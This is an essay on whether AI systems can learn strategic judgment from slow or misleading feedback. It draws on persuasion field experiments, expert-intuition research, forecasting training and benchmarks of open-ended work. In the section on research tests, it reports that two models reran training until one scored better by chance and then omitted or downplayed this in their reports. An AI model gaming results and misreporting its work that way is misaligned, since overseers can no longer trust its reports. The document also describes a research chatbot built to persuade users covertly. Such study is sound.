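Campaigns began using AI for such conversations before anyone knew how well it would work. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that text with thousands of American voters at once and record what they care about, though people in the industry disagreed about the bots' value. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that, earlier in the year, an AI assistant texted undecided voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Taylor won, but a single win doesn't show whether the texts helped.

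Two weeks after the November midterms, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there was still no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies. Tadepalli considers this important because persuasion is one of the few hard-to-score tasks where people can compare test results with real-world outcomes. But the lack of evidence is only a weak sign of failure, because an effect of one percentage point could decide a close race and still be impossible to separate from the other causes of the result.

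A field experiment shortly before the election provides better evidence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who were given a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks in August and September, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fit naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

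The eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the estimated shifts would be about 1 percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero, and about 21 percentage points. The chatbot never mentioned the policy to four in ten people in the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create openings. The others usually read only a sentence or two about it. People in the covert group also found the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

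The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of open persuasion, because the survey came right after the open conversation but often weeks after a covert remark. The covert chatbot was also designed to raise the policy at most once per conversation, and nobody had trained it on the results. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much a system trained for long-term influence could achieve. But the results do show that success in a paid nine-minute debate is poor evidence of influence over people who can change the subject or switch to another chatbot.

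Real campaigns also have rivals. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. Voters in a presidential race have usually heard from both sides already, which may be why chatbots seem to move them less. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris.

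Training a system on long-term influence would require far more data than training it on short debates. Testing whether a new version of a chatbot is 50% more persuasive than the old one takes roughly 120 people per version for a single open conversation, but about 11,400 people per version and eight weeks for covert persuasion. These estimates use the sample-size rule for A/B tests and the amount of noise in Velez and colleagues' surveys. At the experiment's rates of $4 a week for using the chatbot and $10 for the final survey, the covert comparison alone would cost about $960,000.

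## Slow and misleading feedback for human experts and machines

Campaign managers are about as short of feedback as a persuasive chatbot. They run a limited number of campaigns in a career, and each result has many causes besides their decisions. If such feedback is too poor to train a machine, it may also be too poor to train a person. The difficulty of the task would then limit both, and a machine could be bad at strategy and still be as good as any person. Psychologists have long studied when experience improves people's work and when it only makes them more confident, and their findings partly support this claim.

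### Kind and wicked environments

In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?* (2002), the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if people get accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if the feedback is missing or misleading. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes his examples of each. A meteorologist works in a kind environment because tomorrow's weather soon shows whether today's forecast was right. An emergency room physician works in a wicked one, because they have to decide quickly and often never learn how the patient fared later.

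Feedback can also be misleading even when it is prompt and plentiful. In the early 20th century, a physician in a New York hospital became known for diagnosing typhoid before any clear symptoms appeared. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, and his hands carried the infection from one mouth to the next. The patients he picked out therefore did develop typhoid, and each new case made him more confident in his method.

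Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, explain such failures by comparing the setting in which people learn with the one in which they apply what they have learned. Their example is a manager who uses a test to choose job candidates:

| How the two settings compare | Example | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| They match exactly | The test predicts job performance perfectly | Kind |
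| They match apart from random error | The test predicts performance roughly | Kind |
| Some cases are missing from learning | The manager never sees how rejected candidates would have done | Wicked |
| Some cases no longer occur | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| They overlap only in part | New hires get excellent mentors, which makes the test look better than it is | Wicked |
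| They have nothing in common | The manager judges by appearance, which is unrelated to performance | Wicked |

Machines have the same problems. A recommender's log also lacks responses to videos the recommender never showed, and a robot may have to walk on a floor that its simulator didn't include. The distinction between random and systematic error matters for people too. Hogarth and colleagues note that a very noisy "kind" environment can be harder to predict than some "wicked" ones, but more experience helps with the noise and may not help with a systematic mismatch.

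People can also make an environment wicked by reacting sensibly to bad results. Suppose a new production process is better than the old one in 60% of months. A manager who drops it after one bad month has a 40% chance of abandoning it after the first month and never learning that it was better. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. A website can avoid it by continuing to show each version of a page to some visitors at random, but few managers would keep using a process that seems to have failed.

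### Two conditions for expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman, known for experiments on errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studies of experts' successful intuitions, set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), concludes that intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and the person has had enough practice with feedback to learn them. A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

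Stock picking shows why learning requires predictable patterns as well as practice and feedback. Traders get feedback every day, but if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Karpathy's and Wei's lists of what makes a task verifiable cover only practice and feedback. A program that guesses lottery numbers has an exact verifier and can make unlimited attempts, but it will never improve because the draws have no pattern to learn.

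Where both conditions hold, experts can be very good. Chess masters learn to recognize an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over about 10,000 hours of practice. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could identify babies with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive. Firefighting company commanders, who had more than a decade of experience, usually thought of only one plan, and it was usually good enough.

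The record is much worse for long-term predictions about people. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert predictions, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

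Inconsistency was one reason. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments and applied it to new cases. The formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

Political forecasting is similar. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected experts' long-term forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible because small accidents can change history. That may be too strong, since a better method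 might succeed where the experts failed, but their failure suggests that more experience of the same kind would not have helped.

A single profession can contain both kinds of task. The psychologist James Shanteau found expertise in 11 occupations, including test pilots, accountants and livestock judges, and poor performance in seven, including stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. Auditors may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Even weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. Strategy probably also includes both kinds of task. An executive might learn to judge a supplier's reliability but not the effects of a merger.

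### Two hundred decisions

Some simple arithmetic shows how little a leader's record reveals. Suppose an executive makes the right choice 60% of the time when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The A/B-test rule asks for 16σ²/δ² people per version. Comparing a single record with a known rate takes half as many, since only one side is uncertain:

n = 8σ²/δ² = 8 × 0.25 / 0.1² = 200 decisions

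An executive who makes four major decisions a year, each with a clear result, would need 50 years to make 200. Over 20 decisions, the executive would be right 12 times on average, but about 25 in every 100 people who guessed would do at least as well. If journalists profile only the successful executives, readers will draw lessons from lucky guessers as readily as from skilled leaders.

The number of decisions needed falls quickly as skill increases. A person who is right 90% of the time needs only about a dozen to stand out. Large differences in competence are therefore visible even in short careers, and a long record is needed mainly to compare people who already avoid the obvious mistakes and differ only on close decisions.

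This applies equally to a machine that learns only whether each decision succeeded. Restarting from the same state, as Patel requires, would help the machine, but nobody can return a company to an earlier state.

### Keeping score on forecasts

Forecasting tournaments made political judgment easier to learn by changing the feedback. Forecasters give a probability for a precisely worded event by a fixed date, instead of saying that tensions may rise. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). If someone gives an 80% chance of a ceasefire by June, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

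Forecasters get the best average score by reporting what they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average, while an exaggerated 90% scores 0.25 (lower is better). Tournaments also ask enough questions to separate skill from luck, and they have identified superforecasters, who do consistently well across many subjects. Subject expertise adds less than one might expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions in a tournament with 169 participants.

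The scores help only with the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because they don't make the world more regular. They also work best for events in the next few months. A forecast for 2050 can also be scored precisely, but no one can learn from the score until then.

### Training models on past events

A language model can practice forecasting on past events if it doesn't already know the results. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,028 events resolved after the release of its model, GLM-4.5-Air. For each event, the model searched a news archive and gave probabilities on an average of about four dates. The software hid all articles published after each date and rewarded the model according to its Brier score.

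They then tested the model on 230 later events. Their version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so the numbers are higher than in the ceasefire example. Training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly. The answer the model rated most likely was right for 50.5% of events, up from 41.6% before training. Training on only one date per event gave a score of 0.668. The advantage of using several dates was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, for which feedback is normally slowest.

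Most of the improvement came from better use of the evidence. When both versions read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. The articles it found also improved other models' forecasts, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. The trained model still did much worse than the prediction market that supplied the questions, and typically assigned the correct answer about two-thirds of the probability that the market did.

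Other experiments support the same conclusion. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tried several scoring formulas as rewards, and every trained version had a better Brier score than the original model on 965 new questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on questions about future events and rewarded them after the events had happened. Accuracy generally rose over eight days of training.

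The design of the reward can affect both the accuracy of forecasts and how confident they are. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 50,000 questions did best when rewarded on both accuracy and the Brier score. With the Brier score alone, a correct guess at low confidence earned so little that training hardly encouraged the model to search for answers to hard questions. Ye and colleagues found that rescaling rewards within each group of attempts, a common step in reinforcement learning, made forecasts overconfident while barely changing which answer the model favoured. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

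These results are evidence against premise 4, that no stand-in is accurate enough to replace an exact verifier. Real events are noisy feedback, but training on them produced a better forecaster. However, the method relies on the fact that a forecast normally doesn't affect the event, so we can use one election's result to score any number of forecasts, including ones nobody made at the time. A company's records only show what followed the strategy it chose, so we can't use them to score the strategies it rejected.

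### Models and superforecasters in late 2026

Language models have quickly caught up with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the same benchmark by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

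This comparison has two weaknesses. First, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and it admits that the estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this point, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in the answer. Second, the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counted 442 forecasters that did worse than this price and none that reliably beat it. Similar scores on these questions may therefore partly reflect both sides staying close to the market price.

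The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by having ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. It then scores the combined forecast of the ten best bots against that of the professionals, with zero meaning a tie. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, reports a score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. On questions of this kind, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

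Strategy requires predicting the effects of choices. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes this from predicting events and from predicting what will happen if someone makes a particular choice. For example, companies often cut prices when demand is already falling, so a good forecaster may correctly predict lower sales at companies that cut prices, even if sales would have been lower still without the cuts. An executive deciding whether to cut prices needs to know how the cut itself would change sales.

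About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander that models had probably improved since but were still behind top superforecasters. To test forecasts of cause and effect, the institute needs a simulator, because history doesn't show what would have happened if someone had made a different decision. It is using the strategy game Freeciv, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

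Models and people also both forecast worse when the past stops being representative. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One miss at 5% would be weak evidence, but Alexander gives this forecast as one example of how these forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

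### What people learn from a few cases

People in business or politics may object that they learn much more from a decision than whether it succeeded. A company whose product fails can find out which shops reordered it, what customers complained about and when a rival cut its prices. The company can therefore learn several lessons from one failure, and the 200-decision calculation is too pessimistic because it counts each decision as one yes-or-no result.

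Klein's research supports this reply. After recognizing a situation, the fire commanders imagined carrying out their plan before acting, and changed it if they found problems. This resembles tree search in a learned model. They had also spent years imagining fires and talking about them with colleagues. Researchers who interviewed the intensive-care nurses uncovered warning signs that were not yet in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers turned these signs into a course, so new nurses could learn them without first missing them in a sick baby.

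Analogies can also help. Commoncog's *Ill structured domains not wicked* argues that a field such as business may be ill-structured, with no two cases quite alike, without giving misleading feedback. It draws on Cognitive Flexibility Theory, which holds that experts in such fields combine parts of many earlier cases instead of applying one general rule. An executive entering a new country might compare its regulations with those in one past expansion and its customers with those in another.

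But explanations can be wrong, and experience doesn't always correct them. The typhoid doctor had a theory and a long series of cases that seemed to confirm it. Simple formulas did better than the professionally trained clinicians in Meehl's review. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence often reflects how well a story fits together, even when the evidence for it is thin.

Causal understanding probably helps most when people can test parts of a plan separately. An engineer can test a rocket's engine before building the rocket. An executive can find out whether customers understand an offer, but may have no comparable way to test whether a merger will succeed. People can therefore learn more about strategy than they could from counting successes and failures alone, though less than they often believe.

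### Whether machines can do the same

Language models are trained on far more case histories and causal explanations than any person has read, and they can apply general knowledge to a new case. When Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Terra only the forecasting questions, it scored 0.725 (lower is better), slightly better than spreading the probability evenly. With the articles that the trained model had found, its score improved to 0.612, although they had not trained it for this task. It could evidently infer what new facts implied about an event it had never seen.

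Models may benefit less from following a case over time. One version of the trained forecaster kept a notebook on each event that it could read on later dates. It scored 0.630, no better than the version that started afresh each time. This may be because the training didn't reward notes for improving later forecasts. A human apprentice, by contrast, can ask a senior colleague why an earlier judgment was wrong.

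Much of what apprentices learn is also never written down. The nurses could not at first explain how they recognized an infection, so a model trained on medical texts from before the interviews would have missed some of the signs. Models could learn such things by working alongside people, but somebody would have to record what the experts noticed as well as what they decided.

### Speed, breadth and shared experience

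If neither people nor machines learn strategy well, small advantages elsewhere could decide who does better. The most obvious are speed and cost. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, whereas an AI forecaster can answer questions on demand. A company could use one to check hundreds of a plan's minor assumptions, which nobody would pay experts to examine.

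Consistency might also help language models, as it did Goldberg's formulas, but language models aren't automatically consistent. For example, some models judged safety research proposals differently depending on the order in which they read them.

Pooled experience could be AI's largest advantage. An AI adviser that worked for 500 companies, each making four major decisions a year, would take part in 200 decisions about every five weeks. It would still wait years for many of the results, and clients might refuse to share them. Consultancies and investors already pool experience, though no single employee can remember every case.

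The 200 decisions would also have to be reasonably independent. If the adviser told all its clients to expand and a recession followed, it would learn little more than one company could. To find out whether expanding was a good idea, it would need to compare these clients with similar companies that didn't expand, and it might even have to give clients different advice at random. A video site can do this with its viewers, but few companies would accept random advice on a decision such as a merger.

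## Whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

Few companies would accept random advice about a merger, so AI laboratories mostly train models on tasks that a program can check and hope the skills carry over to open-ended work. Dwarkesh Patel describes the plan as millions of verifiable tasks in thousands of training environments. This should produce a model that can make progress on an open-ended project for weeks, despite errors and ambiguity, and learn whatever else it needs along the way. If the plan worked completely, the model could give better advice on winning the 1948 Texas Senate race than the winner, Lyndon Johnson.

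If skill gained on tasks with exact feedback carried over to tasks without it, premise 5 of the argument against search and learning would be false, and nobody would need a simulator of Texas or a judge of campaign plans.

### Patel's and Ord's doubts

Patel doubts that practice on short tasks prepares a model for long ones, such as building a business. He cites a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts (the text it can take in at once) may get worse on long ones. Patel admits that he may be reading too much into the remark. He probably is, because trouble handling a long text is a narrower problem than being unable to carry out a long project.

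Patel (2025) makes a better argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI laboratories pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, which they wouldn't need if models could learn on the job. Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about having to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily be taught to do this. But another biology laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a human worker doesn't need a new training programme for each such task.

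One reply is that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it in every job. Patel accepts this for browsers and similar tools, but not for the many skills that are specific to one company. The spending is still fairly weak evidence against carry-over, because a developer might pay for direct practice even if skills carried over well, as long as practice worked better.

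Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that AI is already speeding up its own development. According to Anthropic, every capability it can measure has "so far followed the same curve", including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. In reply, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that tasks without a checker improve more slowly, along a lower curve.

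Anthropic has two main measurements of how well models do open-ended work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks from Anthropic's staff rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude was about to take a detour, and asked various models what to do next. The best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

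Claude was the judge in both cases, though for the research decisions it could see how the session had turned out. The coding tasks may be easier to check than "open-ended" suggests. Anthropic's example is finding why an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer can tell the problem is solved when the crashes stop. A claim about every capability Anthropic can measure doesn't cover those it can't, and the dispute is mostly about those. Anthropic itself says that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals.

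The two views are compatible up to a point. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of checkable tasks and 40% of uncheckable ones, and both rates have risen 20 points in the past year. The model is improving equally fast at both kinds of task but is still much worse at the uncheckable ones. Whether its success rate on uncheckable tasks keeps rising or levels off matters for predicting what AI will be able to do.

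### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Outsiders rarely know what the large laboratories train their models on, but they can train a small model on one subject and test it on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on mathematics problems. They trained one version with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the same problems. The table shows average scores.

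| Type of test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and detecting false statements | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement helped in all three groups, while imitation badly damaged abilities that had little to do with mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement also changed the model's word probabilities much less than imitation did, as measured by KL divergence. This makes sense because reinforcement strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas imitation trains it to write like another model.

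Some of the gains are probably less impressive than they look. On planning questions, both versions rose from 10.7 to over 65, and such a large jump suggests that the original model often failed to answer in the expected format. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that its untrained model scored only 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it ignored the required format. The study also found that the transfer to other tests came from reinforcement, not imitation.

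Other results are less favourable. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models before and after reinforcement training. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points on the kinds of task the models had trained on and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds, where only six models improved. Skill carried over between mathematics and code, but models trained on those subjects did no better on questions about law, finance and medicine.

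Hu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems from one field at a time, and no version improved significantly outside its field. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found modest transfer from mathematics problems to other mathematics and limited transfer beyond it. The largest models in that study got worse at logic puzzles.

Part of the disagreement may arise because some tests depend on knowledge. Answering a question about two drugs requires knowing what they do, which a small model can't learn by practicing algebra. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on finance also got worse at law and medicine, so the problem isn't confined to training on mathematics and code.

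### From answer keys to conversation

Almost all of these tests have answer keys, so they measure carry-over from one checkable subject to another. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, also tested open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on 5,000 examples, and varied the prompts and the source of the reward. For the two conversation tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a larger language model compared the trained model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. The score is the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

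| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

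Training on mathematics, with a program checking the answers, greatly improved the model's conversation. The gain was 71% as large as the gain from training on conversation itself on Arena-Hard, and 45% as large on AlpacaEval. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, didn't close the gap, scoring only 30.3 on Arena-Hard and 65.0 on AlpacaEval.

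This looks like Ord's lower curve on a small scale, and here the curve levels off. But the untrained model was very poor at conversation, so the first gains may have been easy. The reward model and the final judge may also give high scores to the same kinds of answer, which would favour the version trained on conversation. Differences in length and formatting don't explain its lead, since it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after adjusting for both.

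In the other direction, training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Both kinds of training may mainly bring out a general ability to reason that the model already had. If so, we can't learn much from small experiments about whether far more training would create new abilities.

### Longer tasks and learning during a task

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) tested more directly whether skill from short tasks carries over to long ones. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of hidden checks the new code passed, or zero if it broke something that had worked before. They then tested the model on SWE-Marathon, a set of 20 large projects such as building a copy of an existing product. Experts estimate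 that some would take a person up to 400 hours, and the training included nothing comparable.

The model completed five projects after training, up from one before. If both versions were equally good, the six successes would still be split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time, so this result is weak evidence by itself. But scores also rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on five other coding benchmarks, and the combined improvement is very unlikely to be luck.

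The change in how the model worked is more relevant to open-ended tasks. On one benchmark, its failed attempts before training typically passed 86% of the tests for the requested features. It would leave out a requirement, or test only the cases its program already handled. On tasks it solved only after training, it implemented the whole specification and based its tests on the specification too. Mehta and colleagues, whose company Surge AI sells training data, describe the new skill as "a way of finishing work". Such habits would also help with a product launch, but no specification lists everything customers will want.

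There is still little theory about how far skill from checkable tasks can carry over to open-ended work. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, concludes that nobody can yet predict how performance declines as tasks get longer. It also leaves open whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale at all.

The laboratories' plan also needs models that learn during a task, and there has been clear progress on this. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games of Earthborne Rangers, a strategy board game. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models went in six months from struggling at the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. Both games have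 fixed rules, a clear result and the chance to start again after losing, none of which an executive has when learning from a failed merger.

### Two tests of research

The results of two tests published in October 2026 seem to conflict on whether models can do research. In TasteVal, Sherburn and Jaffe found that Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt. Owen and Bye found in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that two models fell far short of a method that people had invented.

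TasteVal measures efficiency by the computing time needed to reach a given score. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one AI chip. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and a model takes 20, the model is twice as efficient. Twenty-four experts took part, at least two on each task. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay.

Sherburn and Jaffe chose tasks that are easy to verify. After each experiment, the model could see a score based on data very similar to that of the final test. To find out how much this helped, they hid the scoring from two models on four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the best expert's to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts in this comparison could see their scores.

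If the drop is real, it fits Ord's description of a lower curve, but the lag is short. The best models' efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so losing half of it would set a model back by about three months. However, the hidden-score tasks still had a definite goal, and both models nearly always built their own test sets to substitute for the hidden score.

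Owen and Bye, of the research group Epoch AI, gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training language models. They compared the results with a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. That method was published too late for either model to have seen it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

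Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. While working, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its final report. GPT-5.6 Sol left them out of its report.

The lack of a checker can't explain these failures, because Epoch's test had a numerical score too. The tasks probably differed more in how much invention they required. Models could do well on TasteVal by adjusting or combining known methods. Sherburn and Jaffe had a model classify 540 final submissions, and none had a component new to the literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so TasteVal doesn't show that people are more inventive under the same conditions.

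Epoch's comparison was harsher because it measured the models against a published method, which is one that worked after many other human ideas had presumably failed. Giving several human researchers the same problem and the same 3,000 hours would be a fairer test. But coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty, since newer models that had probably learned about the method in training still couldn't fully match it.

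Neither test required models to choose a problem worth solving. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by models with the papers that people in the same fields went on to publish. The models matched the human choices much less closely than human communities do, and using many more models didn't close the gap. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued would count against a model. Still, the result is consistent with TASTE, in which the best model was barely better than chance at predicting which safety proposals experts would prefer.

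### Running a shop

Business trials look much closer to strategy, but some also have an automatic score. In Vending-Bench, by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The second version, released in 2025, lasts a simulated year and scores the model on its final bank balance. The simulator can restart from the same state, so a developer could train a model on a similar game the same way as on chess.

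In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a real shop in Anthropic's office. Claude lost money in the first trial, in spring 2025, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and let staff talk it into discounts. Results were much better in a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, but staff could still persuade the system to consider bad deals. The second phase used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from training.

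The shop's profit is a clear score, but it took weeks to measure, and nobody could replay those weeks with a different pricing policy. Many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing the shopkeeper. A shop with ordinary customers would face fewer tricks, though it might face competitors.

### Professional work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human graders compare each result with a paid freelancer's work and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to Import AI (2026). Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate, compared with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

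This is better evidence of progress on open-ended work than another coding test would be, because no program can decide whether a client would like an animation. But it doesn't show that the progress came from checkable tasks, because laboratories may also have trained their models on design work judged by people or other models. Each project also comes with a brief, so the model doesn't have to decide what is worth making.

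In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from their own workplace, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results against rubrics, to the standard they expect of colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%.

A model that scores 65% can't necessarily do 65% of the job. A chart with the right data, clear labels and a misleading scale would meet most criteria, but nobody should publish it. The rubrics also depend on people who know what good work looks like. Relying on their judgment is reasonable for a chart, but experienced executives may disagree about whether a company should enter a new market.

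### What would count as carry-over to strategy

A convincing test would compare the same model before and after training on checkable tasks. Otherwise, good advice might come from the business books and case histories in the model's initial training data. The test would also need real outcomes and enough independent cases to distinguish skill from luck. None of the trials above meets all these conditions.

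Small businesses could provide enough cases. Suppose researchers randomly assign shops to one of two advisers for a year. Both are versions of a model that can hold a conversation, but one has also had extensive training in mathematics and code. If annual profit growth has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and the additional training improves it by 5, the rule for A/B tests gives

n = 16 × 30² / 5² = 576 shops per version

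A third group, advised by experienced consultants, would show how the models compare with people. Researchers could also test model versions with different amounts of training on checkable tasks. If profits rose steadily as this training increased, that would be much stronger evidence of transfer than one successful model.

A good result would show that the skill carries over to running small shops, which face similar decisions and get sales figures fairly quickly. A national campaign has no such group of comparable cases, but researchers could randomly assign advisers to candidates in hundreds of local elections, where rivals would react to the advice as they would in a larger race.

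A poor result would be harder to interpret, because shop owners might ignore good advice or carry it out badly. The researchers would need to record what each owner did to tell whether the model had given bad advice or had failed at persuading the owner to follow it, which is also part of a strategist's job.
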